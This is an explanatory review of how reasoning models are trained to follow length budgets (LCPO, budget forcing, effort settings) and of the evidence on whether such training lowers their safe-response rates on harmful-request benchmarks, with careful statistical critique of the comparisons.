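# Safety Behavior of Reasoning Models Trained to Follow Explicit Length Budgets

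## Reasoning length, refusals and the problem of comparing models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives a final answer. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and measure its length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Longer traces tend to improve accuracy on hard problems. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found in *L1* that the share of mathematics problems their models solved rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the trace's length, so each doubling of the length raised that share by about the same amount.

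The accuracy takes time and money. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. Customers pay for these tokens as output even though the interface hides them, and the tokens take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. If a response hits a hard limit while the model is still reasoning, the customer can pay without getting an answer. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to start. Developers therefore want shorter traces, or at least traces whose length they can set in advance.

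Some researchers have trained models to reason for a requested number of tokens, or to reason less. Most tests of these models have measured whether they still solve problems. It is surprisingly hard to test whether they still refuse the harmful requests they refused before.

### Three ways to change the length

The simplest way to control reasoning length is to ask in the prompt, but this works poorly on its own. In *s1* (2025), a model given five different token budgets in its prompt used between 7,108 and 8,263 tokens, with no sign that smaller budgets produced shorter traces. Vaguer requests can even lengthen traces. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) added "Be concise." to the start of the system prompt for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its average trace shrank from 1,394 to 1,259 tokens on multilingual exam questions but grew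 from 682 to 880 on harmful requests.

A developer can also cut off or extend the trace from outside, which is called budget forcing. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes software that enforces a maximum by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning stage, so the model has to give its current best answer. To enforce a minimum, the software blocks that marker and can add the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) extends traces in two ways, by adding "Wait" a chosen number of times or by adding it repeatedly until the trace reaches an exact token count. Forcing controls trace length, and in the *s1* experiment it brought the average at the smallest budget down to 1,024 tokens.

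Aggarwal and Welleck object that a forced ending often interrupts the reasoning in mid-step, and at 512 and 1,024 tokens their own trained models scored some 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing did. For the study of refusals, though, forcing has a real attraction. The weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, stay exactly as they were. Any change in behavior must come from the intervention on the trace. (The intervention is a little more than a change of length, since the trace now breaks off at an arbitrary point or contains a "Wait" that the model did not write.)

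The remaining option is to train the weights. A budget-trained model still receives a length budget in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens", but it has been trained to follow it. Aggarwal and Welleck did this with Length Controlled Policy Optimization (LCPO), which rewards correct answers and penalizes missing the requested length. The technique is also used beyond their small research models. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 400 training steps with the same kind of reward, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Other developers leave the budget out of the prompt and either penalize long outputs during training or train on examples with short reasoning traces.

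### What current models offer

Commercial developers now mostly offer effort levels instead of token counts. Anthropic used to let customers set a number of thinking tokens for its Claude models, with a minimum of 1,024. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* says this number is a target rather than a strict cap, and that the system writes it into the prompt. The company has deprecated the setting on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject it and take an effort level from "low" to "max" instead. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance, because the model adjusts how much it reasons on each request and may skip the reasoning trace altogether. The only remaining hard control is a cap on total output, which includes both the reasoning and the answer.

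Google and OpenAI both offer named levels for controlling how much their models reason. Google recommends them for Gemini 3 and later, but kept numeric budgets for its Gemini 2.5 models, with a warning that a model may overshoot or undershoot its budget. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. GPT-6 Astra, for example, returns an error for "none". At any level, OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on complex ones.

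A "low effort" setting is not strictly a length budget, and one company's "low" may not resemble another's. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, ran models from several developers side by side and cautions that their reasoning settings are not directly comparable. Findings about models trained to hit token counts apply to models with effort settings only by analogy. The analogy has some basis, since a setting in the prompt can shorten a trace only if the model has learned to respond to it, and effort levels presumably also rely on some form of length training.

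### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer to a problem whose solution is known. A program checks the answer and gives a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. This method doesn't require example traces, so Aggarwal and Welleck could use about 40,000 mathematics questions paired only with their final answers.

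Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works by comparison. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm scores each against the rest of the group. In the standard version, an answer with reward *r* gets the score

(*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25. The two correct answers score above the mean and become more likely, while the six wrong ones score below it and become less likely. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, unless the reward also depends on something else that differs between the answers, such as length.

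Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on finished texts by raising the probability it assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A model fine-tuned on short traces learns to write short traces, and it also picks up whatever else those traces have in common.

If the training problems are all mathematics, neither procedure shows the model a harmful request. The reward therefore doesn't fall if the model stops refusing such requests, and none of the examples demonstrate a refusal.

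### Counting refusals

A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around refusals, for instance by placing a harmful request in a fictional scene. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts, so a rise in refusals is an improvement only if the model still answers harmless requests.

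Three benchmarks, or standard test sets, recur in this literature:

- HarmBench contains 400 harmful text requests in the form that Zeng and colleagues used.
- StrongREJECT appears as a set of 60 jailbreak queries in the work of Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*.
- AgentHarm covers tasks in which the model has to plan and use software tools. Zeng and colleagues ran 176 of them, built from 44 harmful behaviors with four variants each, and recorded how much of each harmful task the model completed. Lower is better here, but a small model can score near zero because it is too weak to carry out the task. They left such models out.

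Reading hundreds of responses by hand is slow, so both teams used Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to label text safe or unsafe, to label the HarmBench and StrongREJECT responses. The result is a safe-response rate, the share of harmful prompts whose response is labeled "safe". Zeng and colleagues call this rate "refusal accuracy", which can mislead readers, because a response can be safe without being a refusal if the model misunderstood the question, gave only generalities, or ran out of tokens before saying anything useful. Small models often do these things, and a tight length budget could plausibly make them more common, which would raise the safe-response rate without changing the model's willingness to help. A study of refusals therefore has to count them separately.

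Llama Guard's labels are fairly reliable. Zeng and colleagues compared 513 of them with human annotators' judgments and found agreement on 463, or 90%. Llama Guard passed 20 of the 195 responses that the annotators considered unsafe and flagged 30 of the 318 they considered safe. These errors nearly cancel in the overall rate, since Llama Guard labeled 60% of the sample safe and the annotators labeled 62% safe. The result is less reassuring for comparisons between two models, because the published counts pool the whole sample and don't show whether the errors fall more heavily on one model.

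Chance matters too, especially with small test sets. If a model gives safe responses to a share *p* of *n* prompts, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At *p* = 0.6, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points for 60 prompts and 2.4 points for 400. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a measured rate of 60% on 60 prompts is compatible with a true rate of roughly 48% to 72%. Comparisons between models are less certain because both rates carry error. If the two errors were independent, a difference would need to reach about 18 points on 60 prompts, or 7 points on 400, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. In practice both models answer the same prompts, which usually makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but calculating the improvement requires each model's result on each prompt.

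### Two changes at once

A budget-trained model differs in two ways from its starting model, the model as it was before the length training. It reasons for a different number of tokens, and its weights have been trained further. For L1-Exact, the first of Aggarwal and Welleck's models, this further training was 700 steps on mathematics problems. If the budget-trained model refuses fewer harmful requests than its starting model, we therefore can't conclude that shorter reasoning made it less safe, even if the test set is large and the judge is accurate.

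The extra training and the shorter trace could each plausibly affect refusals. Zeng and colleagues conjecture that the extra training may overwrite part of the earlier safety training, and that a shorter trace may leave the model without room to identify a request as harmful. They tested neither conjecture. Comparing refusal rates before and after can't separate the two effects, because it measures only their combined result. Even an unchanged refusal rate wouldn't rule out either one, since they could act in opposite directions and cancel out.

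Careful measurement doesn't help with this problem. Zeng and colleagues tested each shortened model and its baseline with the same prompts, decoding settings and judge, which removes differences in measurement but not in training. The same problem affects a comparison by Balaji and colleagues. They found that the 1.5-billion-parameter L1 model was less safe than the best models of similar size, and attributed this to its training only on science and mathematics data. That may well be right, but they compared L1 with other 1.5-billion-parameter models rather than with its own starting model, and L1 differs from those models in more than its training data.

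Safety training can change how long a model reasons even when it doesn't target length. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports trace lengths for Qwen3-8B before and after several kinds of safety training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the model averaged 7,554 tokens before safety training and 3,449 after training with STAR-1. Someone who saw only that the new model reasoned for less than half as long and refused more might attribute the additional refusals to the shorter traces instead of the safety data.

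Researchers need to check whether reasoning became shorter on the harmful prompts themselves. Zeng and colleagues found that the unmodified Qwen3-8B averaged 11,236 tokens on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 682 on HarmBench. A ceiling of 2,000 tokens would therefore greatly shorten its reasoning on AIME without affecting a typical HarmBench trace. If a model trained to respect that ceiling refused less often, shorter reasoning would be a poor explanation unless the realized length, the number of tokens the model actually produced, had also fallen on the harmful prompts.

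Aggarwal and Welleck made nearly the right comparison for accuracy. They evaluated a version of the same starting model that was trained further under the same 4,000-token context limit but without any length constraint, and L1-Exact scored only about 1% below it. The equivalent safety test would train a control model on the same data for the same number of steps, with no length term in the reward, and then give both models the same harmful prompts.

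## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to obey a requested length

LCPO, which Aggarwal and Welleck published in March 2025, is ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems, with one sentence added to each problem and one term added to the reward.

### The starting model and the prompts

The starting model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, an open reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. It was built from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. The developers of DeepScaleR then trained that model with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, many of them from competitions, with a context of 24,000 tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck reused the same problems, so LCPO introduced no new ones. If L1 refuses less often than the distilled DeepSeek model, the change could have come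 from the DeepScaleR training, before any length training began.

The researchers appended "Think for N tokens." to each problem, drawing N uniformly at random from the whole numbers between 100 and 4,000. N did not depend on difficulty, so an easy problem could come with a request for 3,700 tokens and a hard one with a request for 150. Because N can't be predicted from the problem, the model has to learn to use the added sentence.

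Training ran for 700 steps in batches of 128, with a context limit of 4,000 tokens. If each batch held 128 problems, that is 89,600 in total, a little over two passes through the data. The training produced L1-Exact, a model trained to match the requested length. Another 120 steps with a second reward turned L1-Exact into L1-Max, trained to stay under that length. The paper describes only models of 1.5 billion parameters, but the laboratory's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, also lists an 8-billion-parameter version, L1-Qwen3-8B-Max.

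The two modes use different wording. On their project page, Aggarwal and Welleck give "Think for exactly 512 tokens." as an example for the first and "Think for maximum 1024 tokens." for the second. The paper's template leaves out "exactly", so anyone who tests these models on harmful requests should check which wording produces the requested lengths.

### The reward for hitting a length

The reward for L1-Exact is

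*r* = *c* − *α* · |*N* − *n*|

Here *c* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, *N* is the requested length, *n* is the length of the model's output, and *α* sets the penalty for each token by which *n* differs from *N*. Aggarwal and Welleck used *α* = 0.0003 and did little tuning.

With a penalty of 0.0003 per token, a correct answer of exactly the requested length receives a reward of 1, and a correct answer 1,000 tokens too long or too short receives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A wrong answer receives 0 if it hits the target and −0.3 if it misses by 1,000 tokens. Correctness therefore outweighs length unless a correct answer misses the target by more than 1/0.0003, or about 3,333 tokens, which brings its reward below the 0 that a wrong answer of the requested length receives. This is rare with a limit of 4,000 tokens, because the model would have to write nearly 4,000 tokens when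 asked for fewer than about 670, or almost nothing when asked for more than about 3,330.

Despite these small figures, the length term can have a strong effect, because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group. Suppose the model is asked for 1,000 tokens on a problem it can't solve, and it writes four wrong answers of 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their rewards are 0, −0.15, −0.30 and −0.60. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of about 1.2, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.5. These scores are about as large as those in a group where some answers are correct, but they depend entirely on length.

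Doubling *α* in this example would double every reward, the mean and the standard deviation, so the four scores would stay the same. The scores also stay the same when all the answers are correct. So in the standard version of GRPO, *α* balances correctness against length only on problems that the model solves some of the time. On problems it always solves or always fails, it learns only about length, however small *α* is. Without the length term, it would learn nothing from those problems.

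The reward also falls when a response is shorter than requested. A model that solves a problem in 300 tokens loses reward if the prompt specified 2,000. Aggarwal and Welleck intended this, since they wanted L1-Exact to match the target length even when fewer tokens would do.

### The reward for staying under a length

L1-Max uses a different formula:

*r* = *c* · clip(*α* · (*N* − *n*) + *δ*, 0, 1)

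The clip function replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The constant *δ* is 0.5. The paper gives *α* = 0.0003 only for the first formula, so using it for the L1-Max values below is an assumption. The requested length in this example is 2,000 tokens.

| Output | L1-Exact reward | L1-Max reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 tokens | 0.49 | 1 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
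| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Correct, 3,700 tokens | 0.49 | 0 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

In L1-Max training, a correct answer that uses the whole budget gets half the full reward. The reward rises to 1 for a correct answer about 1,667 tokens under budget and falls to 0 for one about 1,667 tokens over. Aggarwal and Welleck chose this gradual penalty instead of a hard limit because GRPO learns from differences in reward, and because they wanted a correct answer slightly over budget to score higher than a wrong one.

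Wrong answers earn 0 under this formula, whatever their length. L1-Max therefore learns to be brief only on problems it solves at least some of the time. Its training also kept the first formula for prompts that requested an exact length, so L1-Max can follow either an exact length or a maximum.

L1-Exact is more useful for an experiment on refusals because a researcher can request either longer or shorter reasoning, whereas L1-Max's ceiling can only shorten it. A comparison between the two models is harder to interpret because L1-Max was trained for 120 more steps and with a different reward.

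### How closely the models obey

Aggarwal and Welleck tested L1-Exact at 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. The mean error on mathematics was 3.01% of the requested length. It was 21.22% on GPQA and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and 40.54% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The 3% figure somewhat understates how far individual answers miss the requested length. It compares the average output length with the target, so outputs that are too long cancel outputs that are too short. The paper also reports a root-mean-square error, which doesn't allow this cancellation, and on mathematics it is 18.44%. A single answer to a request for 2,048 tokens could easily be a few hundred tokens off.

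On MMLU the two measures are close, at 40.54% and 42.61%, which suggests that the model misses the target in a consistent direction instead of scattering around it. The errors were largest at the largest budgets, and Aggarwal and Welleck think this is because long reasoning doesn't help much on knowledge questions. The model most likely finishes before it reaches the requested length.

Training L1-Exact for another 500 steps produced L1-Exact+, which followed requested lengths more closely. The root-mean-square length error on mathematics fell from 18.44% to 10.04%, and the mean length error on MMLU fell from 40.54% to 23.57%. Accuracy at the largest budgets fell slightly, perhaps because the stricter model no longer overran its budget on the hardest problems.

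None of these tests used harmful requests, which resemble the training problems even less than MMLU questions do. A model asked to think for 3,600 tokens about a harmful question may well use far fewer, so a study that plots refusals against requested length needs to report the actual length too.

### Accuracy and the 4K control model

L1's accuracy also rose with the budget outside mathematics. On GPQA and the LSAT questions, accuracy increased linearly with the logarithm of length, as it did on mathematics, and on MMLU the relation was weaker (*R*² = 0.66). On AIME 2025, L1-Exact scored 22.5%, but 12.3% with a budget of 1,024 tokens.

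These scores don't show how much accuracy the length training cost, because L1 also trained with far less context than DeepScaleR had, 4,000 tokens instead of 24,000. A model that runs out of room before it answers gets no reward for correctness, so a small context window pushes a model toward shorter reasoning even when the prompt and the reward don't mention length. Aggarwal and Welleck's control model accounts for this, because it had the same 4,000 tokens of context but no length constraint. L1-Max matched its accuracy, often with as little as half the tokens L1-Exact used. L1-Exact's gap of about 1% was mostly on AIME, where Aggarwal and Welleck published separate scores:

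| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, the starting model | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| 4K control model | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| L1-Exact | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max | 27.3% | 21.5% |

L1-Exact lost 15.4 points on AIME 2024, but the control model lost 8.1 points without any length budgets. On AIME 2025, which came out after the developers had trained all of these models, L1-Exact lost 4.8 points and the control model lost 1.9. The exact split isn't very reliable, since AIME has only 30 problems a year and a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. But a before-and-after comparison using only the first and third rows would clearly have overstated the losses caused by the length term.

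The control has two limits. Aggarwal and Welleck don't report how many steps it was trained for, so it may have had more or less further training than L1-Exact. The small context window also shortens reasoning by itself, and both models share it, so comparing them can isolate the effect of the budget sentence and the length term but not the effect of the window.

L1 also became better at short reasoning. At about 700 to 750 tokens per answer, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests, against 41.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that doesn't do long reasoning. In a comparison at similar lengths, L1-Max averaged 47.8% and GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 45.6%, although GPT-4o scored higher on one of the four tests, OlympiadBench. Aggarwal and Welleck report gains of up to 10% over the original reasoning models at equal length.

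L1 has learned to fit a complete line of reasoning into a 512-token trace, so its trace differs from the first 512 tokens of one from DeepScaleR. If a forced cutoff makes DeepScaleR refuse less often, L1 might still refuse as often as before at the same length, because it could reach the step where it considers the request as a whole. But L1 might instead have learned to skip that step.

### What a shorter trace leaves out

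Aggarwal and Welleck looked for such omissions by comparing how often common reasoning terms appeared in outputs of 512 and 4,096 tokens. Words for self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in the long outputs, and words for drawing conclusions were 2 to 10 times as frequent. Most words for exploring other approaches, except "Alternatively", were less frequent in the long outputs.

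If the rates are per token, a 4,096-token output has about sixteen times as many words of self-correction, because it is eight times as long and has twice the rate.

In one of the paper's examples, L1-Exact got a problem wrong when asked for 512 tokens and right when asked for 3,600. The problem asks for the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers, and the correct answer is 540. In the short run, the model set the problem up correctly and reached the sum 104,976 + 186,624, but wrote 391,600 instead of 291,600, took the square root, and answered 625.6 without checking. In the long run, it got the sum right, confirmed the root and answered 540. This single pair was chosen as an illustration, and the longer run may just have been luckier with its addition.

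The finding matters for safety if models sometimes detect harmful requests the way they detect arithmetic errors, by starting to answer and then reconsidering. A short budget would leave fewer tokens for reconsidering. But the evidence is indirect. Counting words like "wait" can't establish whether reconsidering changed the answer, and a model that detects a harmful request in its first sentence doesn't need to reconsider.

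### What the reward means for harmful requests

The training problems were all mathematics, so LCPO never rewarded or penalized refusing a harmful request. Balaji and colleagues later continued training from L1-Exact, replacing the reward's check for correct answers with a safety verdict.

In the formula, *n* is the length of the whole output, including the final answer. The prompt, however, asks the model to "think" for N tokens, and Aggarwal and Welleck often describe the target as the length of the reasoning. The difference hardly matters in mathematics. They found that the ratio of reasoning to answer stayed fairly stable across budgets, and that at short budgets the model often gave just the final answer, which may be a single number.

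When a request is harmful, the length of the answer depends on whether the model refuses. Suppose the reasoning trace and the answer share a budget of 512 tokens. A refusal might take 60 tokens, leaving about 450 for the trace, while a full set of instructions might take 400, leaving about 110. If L1-Exact meets the budget in both cases, its trace is about four times as long when it refuses. Longer reasoning would then correlate with refusal, but this could be entirely because refusing leaves more tokens for the trace. A study would therefore have to report trace length and answer length separately.

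### Other models trained this way

Other teams have used this method or a similar one. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 doesn't reliably keep to a budget in its prompt, and then tested several length rewards on a small arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Only one reward made the model obey consistently. It set a maximum difference from the requested length, which the researchers tightened from 600 tokens to 100 over the first 1,000 of 1,300 training steps so that the model could learn the game before the budget became strict. Some of the resulting traces contained remarks on whether the reasoning was still within budget, so a length reward can evidently change a trace's content as well as its length.

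*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning distributed across computers around the world. Its developers used the L1-Exact reward almost unchanged, but drew the requested length from a small set, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn. They tested this choice by reproducing L1 with targets of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. Their formula counts the whole output, as L1's does, although the prompt's instruction to think for the given number of tokens "before giving a response" suggests that the budget covers only the trace.

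*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes the most developed case, a model from the Korean company NAVER Cloud. The team appended "Think for maximum N tokens" to its prompts, with N set to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. It trained the model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward to teach it to control its length, and then for about 100 steps with the L1-Max reward to teach it to use fewer tokens where it could.

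Length training followed supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate model trained on human preferences scored only the final response, not the trace. This stage also included a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the supervised model, which predates the length training. The earlier reinforcement learning had no such penalty, and the length training built on the same settings.

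If the length training weakened refusals, the last stage could have restored them. The L1 models had no such stage, so even if they refuse less after length training, a commercial model that gets safety training afterwards may not. Good refusal rates in the commercial model also would not show that the length training was harmless. To find out, researchers would have to test refusals immediately before and immediately after the 400 steps.

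*HyperCLOVA X THINK* contains no such test. Its evaluations cover Korean knowledge and language, mathematics, coding, translation and questions with images, and none measures refusals or jailbreak resistance at any stage. The team lists its safety measures, including filtered data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful output) and "refusal sampling", and cautions that it can't fully guarantee harmless responses. The section on length training also gives no figures for how well the finished model keeps to its budgets.

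### A second method called LCPO

The acronym LCPO is also used for Length Controlled Preference Optimization, which Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*. Models trained with this method write less but don't take a requested length.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of texts, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Hong and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each problem and kept only the problems it solved all 16 times. For each of these, they used the shortest answer as the preferred text and the longest as the rejected one. Since both were correct, training on the pair favored brevity and whatever else distinguishes the model's short answers from its long ones.

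About 800 training samples and 50 steps were enough to cut the average output of a 7-billion-parameter model by more than half. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the average fell from 4,223 to 2,033 tokens, while accuracy fell from 92.2% to 91.4%. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the average fell from 1,677 to 796 tokens and accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

A refusal rate reported for "an LCPO model" could therefore come from either method. The preference-based version trains for far fewer steps, so the model has less opportunity to lose its earlier safety training. However, it can't produce both long and short traces on request from the same weights, as L1 can, and this ability makes L1 useful for testing the effect of length.

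## Refusals in length-controlled models and in the models they were trained from

The most direct evidence on the safety of budget-trained models is an April 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues. They gave 400 harmful requests from HarmBench to L1 models of three sizes and to the models that L1 appears to have been trained from. The safe-response rate hardly changed at two sizes, but fell by 10 percentage points at the third, on Qwen3-8B. That drop is probably real, but it's much less clear that shorter reasoning caused it.

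### Models and measurement

Zeng and colleagues used released weights for the L1 models instead of training their own. They included other methods of shortening reasoning if the developers had published usable weights, the code was complete enough to rerun, or the method needed no training. The models range from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but only Qwen3-8B has a broad set of methods to compare. The only method tested at 32 billion parameters is O1-Pruner, which fine-tunes a model to write shorter traces and, despite its name, removes no weights. With one shortened model at that size, readers can't separate the method's effect from the model's, so O1-Pruner provides little evidence about the effect of length.

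All models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt gets one reproducible response. This removes random variation from sampling, but it also hides borderline cases, since a model that would refuse a request six times out of ten when sampled may be counted as refusing it.

The audit of Llama Guard's labels against human judgments allows a rough correction. If Llama Guard errs at the audited rates on both models in a comparison, the measured gap is about a fifth smaller than the real one, so a measured loss of 10 points corresponds to a real loss of about 12.

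### Results at three sizes

| Starting model | Safe responses before | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 21.5% | 20.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.5% | 29.0% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 58.8% | 58.0% |

Out of 400 prompts, Qwen3-8B gave about 275 safe responses, L1-Exact about 235 and L1-Max about 232. If the errors in the rates being compared are treated as independent, each L1 model's drop in the safe-response rate from Qwen3-8B has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Both drops are around three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation even after allowing for the several methods in the study. The size of the drops is far less certain. For L1-Exact, the 95% interval runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points.

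The safe-response rates of the two smaller models fell by less than 2 points each, with standard errors of about 3, so these changes are indistinguishable from zero. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the effect of L1 depends on the starting model. That's plausible, but the small models gave few safe responses to begin with. The L1-Exact version of Qwen3-8B gave about 15% fewer safe responses than the original. The same proportional loss would have lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate by only 3 points, which a test of 400 prompts can't reliably detect. At 7 billion parameters the loss would be between 4 and 5 points, which is also too small to detect reliably. The results are therefore compatible with length training doing the small models no harm, or as much harm proportionally as it did Qwen3-8B.

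Judging errors make the smallest model's score even less informative. At the audit's error rates, about 9 of DeepScaleR's 21.5 points would come from unsafe responses that Llama Guard missed. Some of the rest may come from confused or empty answers because the model is too weak to give useful help.

On AgentHarm's tool-use tasks, Qwen3-8B completed 55.5% of the harmful work on average, L1-Exact 61.7% and L1-Max 61.3%. These increases are in the same direction as those on HarmBench but are weaker evidence. If every task were scored as simply completed or not, the standard error of the difference would be a little over 5 points, nearly as large as the change. Partial credit reduces that error by making individual scores less variable, but the tasks are four variants each of 44 behaviors, so they carry less information than 176 unrelated tasks would. A higher completion score could also come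 from better planning instead of greater willingness, because the measure combines the two.

General deterioration probably doesn't explain the Qwen3-8B result, because on the same base L1 raised multilingual exam scores by 2.3 points and scores on FaithEval, a test of whether a model sticks to the text it is given, by 3.2 points. On DeepScaleR, by contrast, safety barely changed and the FaithEval score fell by 16 points.

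### Which models L1 started from

All of these comparisons depend on correctly identifying the model that each length-controlled model was trained from. Aggarwal and Welleck's paper identifies it for the 1.5-billion-parameter version, *L1 Qwen 1.5B Max*, although the model card on their laboratory's account, l3lab, is empty. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *L1 Qwen 7B Exact*, the hosting company Featherless lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. That matches the baseline Zeng and colleagues used, though a hosting company's description is weaker evidence than the developers' own.

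The 8-billion-parameter models are the most important and the worst documented. Featherless has a page for each, and the two pages conflict. *L1 Qwen3 8B Exact* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the base, which is hard to reconcile with the name Qwen3. *L1 Qwen3 8B Max* (2025) says that the model uses the Qwen3-8B architecture. This is plausible but doesn't identify the base model, because another reasoning model in the study, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, has the same architecture and different weights.

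Judging by its name, the L1 model was most likely trained from Qwen3-8B, as Zeng and colleagues assumed. If it wasn't, part of the 10-point gap between the two models could come from differences that existed before the length training. Anyone could check this by comparing the models' public weights. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the L1 weights should be much closer to those of the true starting model than to those of a related model.

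The larger L1 models, which show the only clear safety loss, are also the L1 models about which least is known, and it is unclear how they were trained. The L1 paper doesn't cover them, and Hugging Face lists their last updates in July 2025, four months after the paper, so the number of steps, the data and the reward may have differed from those it describes. Zeng and colleagues classify L1 at every size as "distillation", which usually means training on another model's outputs, but LCPO trains a model on its own attempts.

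### Whether length explains the loss on Qwen3-8B

If trace length determined how often a model responds safely, models with traces of similar length should respond safely at similar rates. Qwen3-8B is the best model for checking this, because Zeng and colleagues shortened its reasoning in several ways.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Mean trace on HarmBench, in tokens | Safe responses | Change in points | Change in standard errors |
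|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 682 | 68.8% | | |
| L1-Exact | about 550 | 58.8% | −10.0 | 3.0 |
| L1-Max | 505 | 58.0% | −10.8 | 3.2 |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3% | −3.5 | 1.1 |
| Preference-trained | about 650 | 65.0% | −3.8 | 1.1 |
| "Be concise." prompt | 880 | 63.0% | −5.8 | 1.7 |

(The two approximate lengths follow from the study's efficiency scores, which combine length and safety by a formula given below. The standard errors again treat the two rates as independent.)

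L1-Max and TokenSkip are the most useful pair to compare because their average trace lengths differ by only 5 tokens. TokenSkip's rate of safe responses was 7.3 percentage points higher, a gap that average length can't explain. The gap is 2.1 standard errors, only just beyond what chance would often produce, and it would be less convincing if it had been picked out from many comparisons after the fact.

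Zeng and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence on this point in an analysis done for a different purpose. They resampled the test prompts 10,000 times, using the same resampled prompts for every method, and each time identified the methods on the "frontier", meaning that no other method had both shorter traces and a better score. TokenSkip was on the HarmBench frontier in 99.8% of the resamples, so L1-Max was almost never both shorter and safer than TokenSkip. Their average lengths were very close, so L1-Max must often have had the shorter traces and was therefore probably very rarely safer. The unmodified model was on the frontier in 91.2% of the resamples, which suggests that TokenSkip and the preference-trained model each lost a little safety, though the evidence falls short of the usual standard.

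The interpretation of the TokenSkip result depends on what Zeng and colleagues ran, which they describe inconsistently. The original method fine-tunes a model on traces from which less important tokens have been removed. Zeng and colleagues label TokenSkip "training-free" in their list of methods, but when they explain how they selected methods, they group it with those they reproduced from public code because no weights were available, not with those that need no training. The second description fits the original method better, but only the code or the resulting weights could establish which is correct.

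If TokenSkip was fine-tuned, the equal-length comparison is between two kinds of training and shows that the kind matters. If it left the weights alone, the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the extra training, since only L1-Max's weights would have changed. Even then, the comparison doesn't justify attributing 3.5 points of L1-Max's drop to shortening, as in TokenSkip, and the other 7.3 to training. Five hundred tokens from TokenSkip may cover more steps than 500 tokens of ordinary prose from L1-Max, so the models may not have done equal amounts of reasoning.

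Average trace length can also mislead because it partly depends on how often a model refuses. If traces that end in a refusal are shorter than traces that plan a harmful answer, a model that refuses more often will have a lower average for that reason alone. Two models could both average 500 tokens even though one reasons much less on the requests it ends up answering. Publishing the length and label for each prompt would let readers compare responses to the same request, which is far more informative than comparing averages.

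Unlike length-control training, the "Be concise." prompt changes no weights. It made traces 29% longer on harmful requests, yet the safe-response rate fell by 5.8 points. If the drop is real, something other than shorter traces caused it. But the drop is 1.7 standard errors, so it may be noise, and the same prompt improved the score on AgentHarm.

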